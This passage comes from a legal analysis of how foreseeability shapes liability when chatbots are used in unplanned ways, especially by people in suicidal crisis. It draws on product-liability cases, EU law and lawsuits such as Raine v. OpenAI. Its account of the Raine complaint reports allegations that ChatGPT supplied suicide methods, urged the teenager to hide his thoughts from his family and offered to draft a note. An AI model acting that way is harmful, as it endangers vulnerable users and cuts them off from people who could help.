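The statement about diagnosis and treatment limits what OpenAI adopted, but perhaps less than the company would like. Under the American approach to intent, such a statement is one piece of evidence, and a court could consider it alongside a design that invites people to upload laboratory results. The comparison with bogus incense only goes so far, because those labels were shams, whereas many people really will use ChatGPT Health to prepare for an appointment or to understand a doctor's letter. It is harder to say whether a reasonable person would conclude that OpenAI also intends the product to interpret symptoms. That would depend on how the product behaves when someone asks it to.

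Users found the purpose of Anthropic's Cowork before the company built it. Anthropic released Claude Code, an agent for programmers, in February 2025, and people soon used it for holiday research, slide presentations and clearing out their email. Anthropic has acknowledged that it expected developers to use Claude Code for coding, and that they quickly began using it for almost everything else. It then introduced Cowork, as a research preview, to offer the same kind of agent to people who don't program. Cowork can read, edit and create files in a folder the user chooses.

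With Cowork, Anthropic adopted office work as a use, so it can't claim to be surprised when the agent deletes the wrong folder of invoices. But this doesn't make Claude Code a product for emotional support, which Anthropic has said Claude is not designed for. Adoption covers only the use a company takes up, so the programmer's confession remains unplanned even though it was among the "everything else" that people might bring to a coding tool.

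Adoption of a use also applies only to a particular product and the company that offers it. If the office worker asks about two medicines in ChatGPT, that is a use OpenAI has promoted. If the same question goes to another company's productivity tool built on an OpenAI model, that company hasn't offered this use, and OpenAI's marketing doesn't count as an offer by that company. OpenAI would still struggle to argue that the question was hard to foresee.

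If duties attached only to adopted uses, companies would have a reason to stay silent about other uses. A company could watch a risky use grow and earn money from it without ever mentioning it in an advertisement. It might even avoid safety work, because preparing for a use could look like endorsing it. The FDA's treatment of warnings suggests letting a company make an unplanned use safer without treating that work as evidence of intent. Otherwise a vendor's lawyer might remove the one instruction that would help the programmer, which tells the coding assistant what to do when somebody mentions suicide, for fear that it makes the product look like a counsellor.

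## Foreseeable use and misuse in liability law

A company that stays silent about a risky use can sometimes avoid rules that depend on a product's stated purpose, but it is harder to avoid a lawsuit that way. When an injured person sues, courts consider how a careful maker should have expected people to use the product, whether or not the maker intended or advertised that use. American courts worked out much of this law in cases about ordinary goods such as furniture polish, cologne and cars.

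### Negligence and strict liability

An injured person can usually sue the maker of a product in two ways. In negligence, the claimant must show that the maker owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused the harm. In strict liability, the claimant doesn't have to show carelessness, only that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. If a lemonade bottle bursts because of a hairline crack, a bottler that inspected its bottles properly may not be liable in negligence but may still be strictly liable.

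Strict liability is less strict than its name suggests when a claim concerns a product's design. The American Law Institute publishes summaries of the law, called restatements, which many courts follow. *Restatement Third, Torts* (Henderson, Patterson and colleagues, 1997) reproduces the one on product liability that the institute approved in May 1997. Section 2 divides defects into three kinds. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's intended design, and the maker is liable for it no matter how careful the maker was. A design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks and the product is not reasonably safe without it. Much the same test determines the third kind of defect, inadequate warnings or instructions.

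A harmful reply to the suicidal programmer would rarely be a manufacturing defect, because the model would be working as its developer built it. The programmer's family would have to base their claim on the model's design or the lack of warnings. Foreseeability matters for those claims in strict liability as well as in negligence.

The New Mexico Supreme Court's jury instruction *Foreseeable risk of injury; misuse* (2025) limits a supplier's duty to uses "for a purpose or in a manner which could reasonably be foreseen". Foreseeability also determines which risks count against a design and which dangers call for a warning, and it limits the harms a maker is liable for. Under *Pittway Corporation, et al. and The Ryland Group v. Stephon Collins*, a decision published by the Maryland Courts, a defendant is not liable if the injury was not a foreseeable result of its conduct, or if someone else's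 later negligence was too extraordinary to anticipate. A developer might invoke that rule if an employer had removed the crisis instructions from its assistant.

Misuse does not automatically free the maker from liability. *When Is Misuse Reasonably Foreseeable?*, in In Compliance Magazine, explains that earlier American law was narrower. A leading case referred to products unsafe for their "intended use", and the previous restatement excluded injuries from mishandling and excessive use. The 1997 restatement refers to reasonably foreseeable uses, and its comments on design and warnings extend this to foreseeable misuse. Misuse therefore bears on whether the product was defective in the first place. The programmer may have broken the employer's rule that the assistant is for work only, but this does little to help the maker if a careful company would have expected some employees to break it.

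### The candle and the car boot

One evening in June 1969, 17-year-old Nancy Moran and a 15-year-old friend were in the basement of a house in Maryland when they noticed that a lit candle had no scent. The friend poured some of Fabergé's Tigress cologne onto the candle just below the flame. The vapour caught fire and burned Moran's neck and breasts. The owner of the house kept the cologne in the basement to deodorise laundry, which was also an unplanned use.

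The cologne was about 82% alcohol and could ignite at 73°F (23°C), roughly the temperature that night. Two Fabergé officials testified that the company knew about the hazard. The aerosol version carried a warning, which the company attributed to its propellant, but the bottle had none. A jury awarded Moran $27,000 and her father about $2,700. The trial judge set the verdict aside, and the Court of Special Appeals of Maryland agreed in *Moran v. Williams* (1974). The appeals court asked whether Fabergé should have foreseen that two teenage girls would try to scent a burning candle by pouring Tigress on it, a framing that almost guaranteed that the answer would be no.

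The Court of Appeals of Maryland, the state's highest court, restored the verdict in *Moran v. Faberge* (1975). It asked whether the harm fell within a "general field of danger" that the company should have anticipated. Homes normally contain both cologne and flames, so a jury could find that Fabergé should have expected them to come into contact. Someone might light a cigarette at a dressing table, for example, or knock the bottle onto a candle. Fabergé could be liable without having foreseen exactly how the accident would happen. The court added that a few more words on a label cost so little that the balance will almost always favour warning people about a hidden danger.

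Judge O'Donnell dissented. Tigress cologne had a 27-year history without accidents, and its vapour ignited only within a quarter of an inch of a flame. O'Donnell accepted that a maker need not foresee the exact sequence of events, but pointed out that in every case the majority relied on, the maker could have foreseen the use as well as the danger. One furniture polish manufacturer already knew of 32 young children who had swallowed its polish, ten of whom had died. A blasting cap manufacturer kept statistics on the children its product injured. In the Fabergé case, nobody had produced evidence that anyone had poured cologne on a candle before.

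In 1980 Connie Daniell shut herself in the boot of a 1973 Ford LTD, intending to die, and remained there for some nine days. She survived and sued Ford because the boot had no inside release and no warning that it lacked one. In *Daniell v. Ford Motor Co., Inc.* (1984), the U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico ruled for Ford without a trial. Judge Baldock held that using a car boot to attempt suicide was unforeseeable "as a matter of law", so there was nothing for a jury to decide. Boots are for luggage and spare tyres, and their shape makes it very hard for an adult to climb in and close the lid. Ford's duty was the same in negligence and strict liability, so the finding defeated both claims. The judge also considered the danger obvious and doubted that a warning would have stopped someone who wanted to die.

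The cases differ in ways unrelated to foreseeability. Only the cologne's danger was hidden, not the boot's. Moran was standing nearby when a friend did something foolish, whereas Daniell had sought out the danger. The decisions also carry different weight, because Maryland's highest court was settling its own state's law, while a single federal trial judge was applying New Mexico's.

But the description of the use mattered too. Judge Baldock remarked that this was not a case of someone getting trapped by accident. An inside release would have freed Daniell, and it would also have freed a child who got trapped playing hide-and-seek. Ford would have found it much harder to win without a trial if the question had been whether anybody, including such a child, might end up locked in a boot.

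A developer sued over the programmer's death would certainly cite *Daniell*, because it concerns suicide. The comparison is weaker than it looks because an assistant's answer, unlike a car boot, can increase or reduce the danger. The programmer cannot know beforehand which it will do, so the danger is at least partly hidden, like the cologne's. The *Daniell* opinion also mentions no earlier suicide attempts in car boots, whereas OpenAI has published estimates of how many of its users talk about suicide. *Raine v. OpenAI* and similar lawsuits put the comparison before the courts.

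### The problem of description

The Maryland courts disagreed about one set of undisputed facts, largely because they described them differently. The difficulty is general, and it can be set out as an argument:

1. A maker answers for a harm only if it should have foreseen the use that led to it.
2. Every use fits many descriptions, some broad and some narrow.
3. Under a broad enough description almost any use is foreseeable, and under a narrow enough one almost none is.
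4. The word "foreseeable" does not tell a court which description to choose.
5. Foreseeability alone therefore cannot settle whether the maker answers for the harm.

The programmer's case shows that the same event can seem likely or unlikely depending on how specifically it is described. It is close to certain that someone will seek personal help from a chatbot. But no product team would have written down that a programmer would mention suicide to this employer's coding assistant at one in the morning, four hours into a failing release, because that is so unlikely.

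Courts disagreed about what counts as foreseeable long before chatbots. The Court of Appeals of Maryland collected examples in one of its opinions. In 1966 one federal appeals court decided that a carmaker could not foresee collisions, and in 1968 another decided that it could. One court thought it unforeseeable that a housewife would splash cleaning fluid into her eye, while another let a jury consider whether paint might end up in the eye of a painter's helper. The Maryland judges thought that many such decisions were stuck in a "semantic and subjective morass". They also quoted the legal scholar William Prosser, who observed that there is always some slight chance of a freak accident, but nobody can predict every detail of any event.

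The fourth premise is the one to dispute. The word "foreseeable" may not settle how specifically an event must be described, but the courts have narrowed the choice. They do not require a maker to foresee exactly how an accident happens, and even O'Donnell agreed. So a developer does not help its case by pointing to details such as the hour of the night or the failing release.

The broadest description doesn't work either, because it doesn't include a danger; most people who ask a chatbot about a break-up come to no harm. Under the Maryland court's test, the injury must belong to the general kind of danger that should have made the maker take care. In the programmer's case, the description would be roughly that some people will tell a workplace assistant they are thinking of suicide, and a bad reply may increase the danger to them.

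The majority and the dissent in *Moran* would look for different evidence. The majority asked only whether the product, in its normal surroundings, might meet something that set off its hidden danger. A claimant could easily show this for a coding assistant, because its normal surroundings include tired and unhappy people. O'Donnell, dissenting, would also have required that the maker could foresee people using the product in the way that led to the harm. A claimant would then need evidence that people confide in coding assistants in particular, and hardly any public evidence of this exists.

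A sensible description of the harm is one that covers roughly the cases a single practical precaution would cover. A warning on the bottle would have covered the smoker and the clumsy owner as well as the girls with the candle. A developer who teaches an assistant to respond well to suicidal messages likewise doesn't prepare a separate answer for messages sent at one in the morning. Neither court laid this down as a rule, although the Maryland court's reasoning comes close to it. A claimant could propose a precaution such as "reply well to everybody", which would cover every possible harm but is too vague to build, so the precaution has to be specific enough for an engineer to test and an accountant to price.

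### Whether general-purpose makers can foresee enough

Developers can object that they face too many uses, even when those uses are described at a sensible level of generality. Fabergé had to consider flames, eyes, skin and perhaps a toddler drinking its cologne. People ask a general-purpose system for help with medication, grief, tax returns, custody disputes and home wiring, each with its own dangers. Any of these uses looks foreseeable once someone has named it, and a jury sees only the one that went wrong. If every such use counts, the developer in effect insures its users against everything they do. It might then limit the product to a few safe tasks, which would hurt the many people who use it for other things without trouble.

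Hindsight makes uses look more predictable than they were, and O'Donnell quoted Prosser's worry that juries would "foresee" freakish events merely by describing them in vague outline. Under an older Restatement comment, which both the majority and the dissent in *Moran* quoted, a maker may assume normal use unless it has special reason to expect something else. But the comment gives little protection to a company that sells a system for nearly every use, because hardly any use of it is abnormal.

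The objection also rests on a mistake about what a claimant has to show. The programmer's family would need to prove only that the developer should have expected this kind of danger, not that it could list every use of its model. Suicidal messages are no harder to expect when users also ask about custody disputes and home wiring. Developers are better informed than most manufacturers. The furniture polish company learned about poisoned children from injury reports, whereas a chatbot company can often examine the conversations, as OpenAI did to produce its estimates.

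What a maker can foresee also changes with time. The Court of Appeals of Maryland discussed a 1959 case in which caustic chemicals in ready-mix cement injured a man laying concrete in his cellar. The court in that case held that the supplier, which made the product for professionals, could not have foreseen that an untrained homeowner would use it. By 1975, shops sold ready-mix widely to amateurs, and the Court of Appeals observed in a footnote that the same facts might then lead to a different result. Similarly, a developer could reasonably fail to foresee that people would confide in a coding tool, but not after it kept finding such conversations in its logs. Its obligations to existing customers would then depend on duties that arise after sale.

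The objection still holds for uses that really are new, and for small deployers that never see a conversation. For every maker, too, a foreseeable risk does not create liability on its own. Everybody can foresee that a kitchen knife will cut someone, but the claimant must still show that the maker could reasonably have done something about it.

### What a safeguard is worth

American courts have two main tests for a defective design. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. About half the states have dropped or restricted that test in favour of the other, the risk-utility test, according to *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations* (Clune, 2024). The consumer-expectations test would also be awkward to apply to the programmer's case, since few people have a settled expectation of how a coding assistant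 should answer a message about suicide.

The risk-utility test weighs the risks of a design against the disadvantages of changing it. A model jury charge from the New Jersey Courts quotes the legal scholar David Owen, who asks whether leaving out the particular feature the claimant proposes was right or wrong on balance. This limits the comparison to the effects of that feature. A developer can't defend a missing safeguard by listing everything its assistant does for programmers, because the assistant would do nearly all of it with the safeguard in place.

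Suppose a coding assistant has 2 million users, and 0.01% of them have a conversation with it during a crisis each year. Suppose also that a safeguard would prevent serious harm in 1% of those conversations, and that each serious harm counts as a loss of $10 million. These numbers are illustrative.

2,000,000 × 0.0001 = 200 crisis conversations a year

200 × 0.01 = 2 serious harms prevented

2 × $10,000,000 = $20,000,000 expected benefit a year

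We can also assume that the developer spends $3 million a year to build, test and run the safeguard, and that it interrupts 10,000 users who were in no danger. If each interruption wastes $20 of a user's time, that adds $200,000, for a total cost of $3.2 million. With these figures the safeguard is clearly worth having, and a developer that left it out would have trouble justifying that.

The probabilities are the shakiest part, and the result depends heavily on them.

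| Assumption changed | Crisis conversations a year | Harms prevented | Expected benefit | Worth $3.2 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 200 | 2 | $20 million | yes |
| crisis rate of 0.1% | 2,000 | 20 | $200 million | yes |
| crisis rate of 0.001% | 20 | 0.2 | $2 million | no |
| safeguard works in 5% of cases | 200 | 10 | $100 million | yes |
| safeguard works in 0.1% of cases | 200 | 0.2 | $2 million | no |
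| crisis rate of 0.001% and safeguard works in 0.1% | 20 | 0.02 | $200,000 | no |

The safeguard breaks even at 0.32 harms a year, or about one every three years. That threshold is low, but a tenfold error in either probability is enough to put the expected number of harms below it.

A company can estimate the crisis rate by examining its own conversations, with the errors that any classifier makes. It is harder to learn how often a safeguard prevents harm, because the company would have to know what would have happened without it. The safeguard could also cause harm. If an abrupt referral to a crisis line helped 1% of these people but caused serious harm to another 0.5%, the net benefit would fall to $10 million, and if it harmed as many as it helped, there would be no net benefit. A developer that adds a safeguard without testing the replies can't assume that it has reduced the risk.

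Uncertainty about the crisis rate is also a poor reason to do nothing. Suppose the developer thinks rates of 0.001% and 0.1% are equally likely. The benefit of acting is $2 million at the lower rate and $200 million at the higher one, so the expected benefit is $101 million. Planning for a rate in between, such as 0.01%, would put the benefit at only $20 million. When a company does not know whether a danger is rare or fairly common, the chance that it is common accounts for most of the expected benefit of acting.

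OpenAI's figure for the share of ChatGPT users who are suicidal in a given week, 0.15%, is well above any rate in the table. Among 2 million users, that would be 3,000 people. Even if no other users were suicidal that year, a safeguard that worked for 1% of them, or 30 people, would be worth $300 million. The rate may well be lower for a coding assistant, but a developer that assumed it was 150 times lower would need to explain why.

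The result of this calculation depends on how the use is described. If a court considers only the exact conversation the programmer had, the probability is practically zero and no safeguard would be worth its cost. This approach wrongly charges the whole cost of the safeguard to one conversation when it would protect people in all 200. The result also depends on scale. Under the original assumptions, the expected benefit for an employer with 2,000 programmers is only $20,000 a year, so it would make no sense for each such employer to spend $3.2 million on its own version.

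The Court of Appeals of Maryland treated warnings as nearly free to add, but Open Casebook's *Products Liability*, a set of teaching materials, points out that when warnings multiply, they desensitise or confuse the people who read them. If an AI assistant printed a crisis number after every gloomy remark about a deadline, programmers would soon learn to ignore it, including any who needed it.

### Foreseeable use in European law

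European law deals with foreseeable behaviour both before and after harm occurs. Article 3 of the AI Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use of an AI system that does not accord with its intended purpose but may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. Confiding in a coding assistant at work easily fits that definition. But the assistant isn't a high-risk system, so its provider has no duty under the Act to plan for such misuse.

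The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), expressly counts software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text gave the date as 9 December, which was corrected in May 2026. People can claim compensation for death, physical injury and medically recognised damage to psychological health.

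Under Article 7, a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all circumstances, including the product's presentation, its instructions and its "reasonably foreseeable use". Foreseeability is therefore one factor among several, whereas in New Mexico an unforeseeable use ends the claim. A notice that an assistant is for programming only would count as part of its presentation but wouldn't decide the case. Article 15 also prevents a manufacturer from using a contract to exclude its liability to an injured person.

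The European Commission's proposal, which EU Monitor reproduces in *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495* (2022), referred to reasonably foreseeable "use and misuse", but the adopted article mentions only use. A manufacturer could argue that lawmakers meant to leave misuse out, but that reading would exclude too much, because confiding in a work tool may break an employer's rules and still be a use that any careful company would expect.

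The programmer's family would have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the Directive makes this easier. A court must presume a defect if an obvious malfunction during reasonably foreseeable use caused the damage. That may not help the family, since a harmful reply to a confession need not look like a malfunction. A more suitable presumption applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect or a causal link is likely, though the company may rebut it. Once a claim is plausible, courts can also order the company to disclose relevant evidence, which could include logs showing how often people had already confided in the assistant.

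A developer might recast its objection about endless uses as the development-risk defence, under which a maker escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge at the time. The standard is demanding because it depends on what was discoverable, not on what one company had noticed. For example, anybody can find out how a coding assistant responds to a suicidal message by typing one. For a product that the maker can still update, the relevant time can extend well beyond its launch.

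EU member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey by the law firm Reed Smith, found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by the summer. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken early steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Germany has since finished. Its parliament passed the law on 8 October, and the official gazette published it on 27 October (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). In Austria, consultation on a ministry draft closed on 12 November, but the government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December. Other countries may also have finished since the summer.

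National laws will also differ. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) reports that Finland's draft omits the development-risk defence, while Germany and several other countries keep it. Each country also decides whether to compensate non-material losses such as pain and suffering, which could be a large part of a claim over a mental health crisis. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports on the gaps left by the withdrawal of the EU's planned AI Liability Directive and on renewed calls for such rules.

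Products on the market before 9 December stay under the 1985 directive, which did not settle whether software was a product. If the employer's assistant went on sale in 2025, the old rules may still apply, even in Germany. A court would first have to decide whether replacing the model inside an existing assistant puts a new product on the market.

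## Foreseeability in the lawsuits over chatbots

American courts have only begun to apply these rules to chatbots. Families, users and state governments have sued over deaths, delusions and bad medical advice, but so far courts have mostly decided whether a case may continue and in which court. *Raine v. OpenAI* is the most relevant to foreseeability because OpenAI has expressly pleaded that a user's conduct was unforeseeable.

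### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. The *First Amended Complaint*, which their lawyers at Edelson PC prepared that autumn, alleges that ChatGPT had a defective design and that OpenAI failed to warn of its dangers. Each claim is brought in both negligence and strict liability.

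Raine's parents allege that he started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024. He asked about geometry, chemical formulas and Spanish verbs, and then about universities and the rules for teenage drivers. In late autumn he told it that he felt lonely and anxious, and that it calmed him to know he could end his life. His parents allege that ChatGPT was giving him information about suicide methods by January, urged him to hide his suicidal thoughts from his family, and offered to draft a suicide note. His daily use rose from under an hour in December to nearly four hours in March. If the account is accurate, relational drift occurred within a few months.

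The parents rely largely on OpenAI's own instructions and software to show that the company could foresee such conversations. They say that its 2022 guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse any discussion of self-harm. In May 2024 OpenAI replaced those guidelines with the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. In mental health conversations, the models were now supposed to let users feel heard, offer crisis resources and not change or quit the conversation. A February 2025 revision listed self-harm under risky situations instead of disallowed content, though it still barred the model from encouraging or enabling self-harm. OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of Raine's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. The parents allege that no safeguard then ended the conversations or alerted them.

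The parents claim that the change of instructions caused their son's death, which is harder to prove than foreseeability. In one reply they quote, ChatGPT wrote that he did not owe anyone his survival. The February instructions also required the model to avoid normalising harmful behaviour, so it may have failed to follow them. Whether the fault lay in the instructions or in the model's failure to follow them, a company that writes instructions for conversations about suicide expects its product to have such conversations.

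OpenAI answered the lawsuit on 25 November 2025. Carrier Management (2025) reported that the company called the death a tragedy but said the full chat history showed ChatGPT had not caused it. According to OpenAI, Raine told the chatbot that he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it, and that people he turned to for help had ignored him. The company also said ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times.

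The public can't yet weigh these accounts properly. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says the original complaint quoted selected parts of the chats without enough context. The company gave the court the transcripts under seal, and the family later chose to keep only part of them sealed. The 377 flags and the 100 referrals come from the same chats, and both figures can be right, since a chatbot can recommend a crisis line and still answer a dangerous question a few messages later. The referrals help OpenAI argue that it took care, but not that the danger was unforeseeable, because OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to make them.

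### The five kinds of use in OpenAI's defence

In the central sentence of its answer, quoted by Futurism, OpenAI pleads that, to the extent that anything caused the death, Raine caused or contributed to it by his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. Defence lawyers often plead every argument they might want later, so the list is a poor guide to what OpenAI would emphasise at trial. But the five terms mean different things, and only "unforeseeable use" concerns foreseeability.

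According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations as Potential Cause*, OpenAI says that Raine broke several of its rules by using ChatGPT without a parent's permission, using it for suicide and self-harm, and bypassing its safety measures. These rules match the five terms only roughly.

| Term | What it depends on | Rule or fact that could support it |
|---|---|---|
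| misuse | the product's instructions, terms and evident purpose | the rules against self-harm and against bypassing safeguards |
| unauthorised use | whether this person had permission | the rule that under-18s need a parent's consent |
| unintended use | what OpenAI meant ChatGPT for | OpenAI's instructions and marketing |
| unforeseeable use | what a careful maker would have expected | none of the rules by itself |
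| improper use | some standard of proper conduct, which the term doesn't specify | probably the same rules as misuse |

A use can fit one of these terms without fitting the others. A 15-year-old who does geometry homework on ChatGPT without asking a parent is an unauthorised user, but OpenAI plainly intends people to get help with geometry. An adult who tells ChatGPT about a bereavement breaks no rule, even if OpenAI never meant to offer bereavement counselling. Both uses are easy to foresee.

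Calling a use "unintended" may not help OpenAI much in California. According to Edelson PC, the state's consumer-expectations test applies when someone uses a product "in an intended or reasonably foreseeable manner", so an unintended use still counts if the maker could reasonably have foreseen it. OpenAI would also have to explain how emotional conversations were unintended when it had told its model how to conduct them.

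OpenAI pleads that Raine's conduct caused the harm "in whole or in part", which leaves room for a more modest defence. A jury might decide that OpenAI should have foreseen his conduct but that the conduct still contributed to his death. It could then divide the blame, so that the misuse reduces the damages without defeating the claim.

### Whether breaking the terms makes a use unforeseeable

According to an extract from the filing published in PC Gamer, OpenAI's terms require users to follow its usage policies, which prohibit using ChatGPT for "suicide" or "self-harm". The company can argue that Raine accepted those terms and that it was entitled to expect him to follow them. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called it amazing that OpenAI would blame a boy for using ChatGPT the way the company had programmed it to act.

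On foreseeability, the breach of OpenAI's rules mostly counts against the company, because a company can't write a rule against conduct it has never thought of. The rule on parental consent shows that OpenAI thought children might use ChatGPT without a parent's permission, and the rule on bypassing safeguards shows that it expected some people to try.

OpenAI could reply that prohibiting a use shows only that the company thought it possible. Lawyers draft terms to cover remote possibilities, and a car-hire firm that forbids racing doesn't necessarily expect its customers to race. This is a fair point, so the family needs other evidence that the conduct was likely, and they have some. OpenAI built software to detect messages about self-harm, and that software repeatedly flagged Raine's messages. The parents also allege that OpenAI did not verify users' ages. If so, it had little reason to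 believe that children were obeying the rule on consent.

The scope of the rule against self-harm is also unclear. It plainly covers someone who asks for help with a suicide attempt. If it also covered someone who says they feel suicidal, OpenAI would be prohibiting the conversations in which the Model Spec told ChatGPT to make people feel heard. On the narrower and more sensible reading, Raine broke no rule when he first confided in ChatGPT, and the argument based on the terms applies only to some of his later requests.

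The claim that he bypassed safeguards could be OpenAI's best argument if the evidence supports it. Someone who spends a week devising ways to trick a model is harder to foresee than someone who gets past a refusal by rephrasing a question. If one extra sentence was enough to get past the safeguard, a careful developer would have found the weakness in testing and assumed that desperate users would find it too.

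The evidence of foresight must also come from before the injury. OpenAI did not publish its estimate of how many users are suicidal until October 2025, six months after Raine died. The estimate can't prove what the company knew in April, although earlier logs might. Raine's parents also cite a remark by Altman that teenagers use ChatGPT as a therapist or life coach and that "we haven't figured that out yet". That remark helps them only so far as it shows what OpenAI knew before their son died. Somebody injured in 2026 could cite the October estimate as evidence of what OpenAI knew beforehand.

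The programmer who confides in an employer's coding assistant may also have broken a rule, but probably a general one reserving the tool for work. Such a rule shows that someone expected employees to use the tool for other things, but it is weak evidence that anyone thought of suicide. It would probably help the programmer's family less than a policy that mentions the danger explicitly can help Raine's parents.

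### What the Garcia ruling decided and left open

Before Raine's parents sued, a Florida mother, Megan Garcia, had persuaded a judge that a chatbot company could owe its users a duty of care. Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google after the suicide of her teenage son, Sewell Setzer, who had used the company's Character.AI app to talk with customisable characters. On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal district court for the Middle District of Florida, allowed most of her claims to continue. According to MLex's *Character Technologies, Google must face US claims over teen's suicide* (2025), these included wrongful death, negligence and product liability. Conway dismissed the claim that the companies had intentionally inflicted emotional distress, because the conduct Garcia alleged was not outrageous enough.

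The defendants had asked Conway to dismiss the case before anyone gathered evidence. A judge ruling on such a request assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a valid claim. Conway therefore did not decide whether Character.AI was defective or had caused Setzer's death.

The judge took a broad view of foreseeability. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quotes her as saying that the defendants "created a foreseeable risk of harm" by releasing the app to the public. She did not require Garcia to show that the defendants could have predicted this boy's conversations. If other judges follow her, plaintiffs will be able to show fairly easily that a chatbot company owes its users a duty of care.

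However, Conway also noted the complaint's many allegations that the defendants already knew of the app's risks. The vendor of a coding assistant could argue more persuasively than Character Technologies that nobody had warned it of similar risks, at least until a conversation showing them appeared in its logs.

In July 2025 the court refused to let the defendants appeal the ruling immediately, and the parties settled in January 2026. As a result, no trial in the case will test whether the risk was foreseeable, whether the app was defective, or whether it caused the death. Soon after the ruling, Goldman warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins of this kind might give plaintiffs false hope.

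*Garcia* also doesn't settle who is responsible for an unplanned use, because Character Technologies sold conversation with characters as entertainment and companionship. A teenager who became attached to a character was using the app much as the company had planned. The Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study* contrasts this with ChatGPT, which OpenAI markets as a general-purpose chatbot. *Raine* is therefore more relevant to a workplace assistant, but the situations still differ because OpenAI had given ChatGPT instructions for conversations about suicide, while the programmer's employer had given its assistant instructions about code.

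### Defences that could end a case first

A chatbot company can win without any court deciding what the company should have foreseen. It can argue that its chatbot is a service rather than a product, since strict liability applies to products. The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software-based service" in its filings. Conway rejected a similar argument in *Garcia* for claims about defects in the app, but she did not extend product liability to the ideas or expressions in the characters' messages.

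Judges have also disagreed about whether social media platforms are products. In 2023 a California state judge dismissed a negligent design claim against Meta because Facebook was more like a service. Later that year a federal judge in California examined each function of the platforms separately to see whether it resembled a product. The claim against Meta failed even though negligence law also covers services, so whether foreseeability matters may depend on which label a court chooses.

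Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act could also end a case early. It protects online services from civil claims over content that other people supply, even if the harm was foreseeable. Social media companies have used it successfully, but it fits chatbots less well because the company's own model generates the replies. A developer might respond that the model learned to write from other people's text. A plaintiff can avoid part of this dispute by challenging the product's design, such as a missing age check, instead of particular replies.

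The First Amendment raises a similar difficulty. Character Technologies argued that its users had a right to receive what the chatbot wrote. Conway allowed the company to rely on its users' rights but was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the output was protected speech. If a higher court holds that it is, claims about a chatbot's words will be much harder to win than claims about its features. That would weaken the case of the programmer's family, whose complaint might rest on only a few sentences in one reply. They would do better to argue that the assistant was badly designed because it had no means of recognising a crisis.

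Developers could also argue that language models are unpredictable, so they can't foresee a reply that nobody programmed. The National Law Review quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wrote in April 2025 that developers don't know precisely why a model chooses one word over another. But the law has not usually required makers to foresee exactly how an accident will happen. A developer that knows its model sometimes gives strange answers has more reason to expect a bad one in a dangerous conversation, even if it can't say when.

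A plaintiff who gets past all these defences must still prove causation. Raine's parents need to show that ChatGPT was a substantial factor in his death. OpenAI's evidence about his earlier suicidal thoughts matters because he might have died without using ChatGPT. However, the same evidence makes his use easier to foresee, because some of a chatbot's hundreds of millions of users will already be suicidal, and crisis safeguards are meant for them.

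### The coordinated cases and the Soelberg suits

*Raine* is now one of twelve California lawsuits against OpenAI that Judge Stephen Murphy has agreed to coordinate so that one judge can manage their common issues (Superior Court of California, *Order Re*, JCCP 5431, 3 February 2026). The plaintiffs who asked for coordination brought seven of the cases. Four of those seven concern people who died, and living users brought the other three. Lawyers in the seven cases allege that ChatGPT made users psychologically dependent on it by remembering intimate details, flattering them and prolonging conversations.

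OpenAI supported coordination, but Raine's parents and a bank suing over another death opposed it. Murphy paused all twelve cases, including proceedings on challenges to the complaints, until a coordinating judge took over. That month OpenAI asked people to reserve judgment until the facts emerged in court. As of early December 2026, no reported ruling in the proceeding appears to have decided any question of foreseeability.

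Tech Justice Law, a litigation and advocacy organisation, and its co-counsel filed four more suits in San Francisco in October 2026 and expect them to join the proceeding. Tech Justice Law says one of the suits concerns the death of a 15-year-old.

Coordinating the lawsuits may help some plaintiffs more than others. Lawyers can use OpenAI's internal records in several cases, but each plaintiff must show what the company should have expected before that plaintiff's injury. For example, a complaint that OpenAI received in March 2025 is useful evidence for someone harmed that June, but not for someone harmed in January.

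In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. First County Bank, the executor of her estate, sued OpenAI in state court, and that suit became part of the coordinated proceeding. Soelberg's estate sued separately in federal court in December. The estates allege that ChatGPT fed his delusions, including a belief that his mother was spying on him.

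OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause the second case because the first covered the same events. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026. He reasoned that a ruling on whether ChatGPT's design led to the mother's death would not necessarily decide whether it led to her son's. He did not rule on whether OpenAI is liable for either death.

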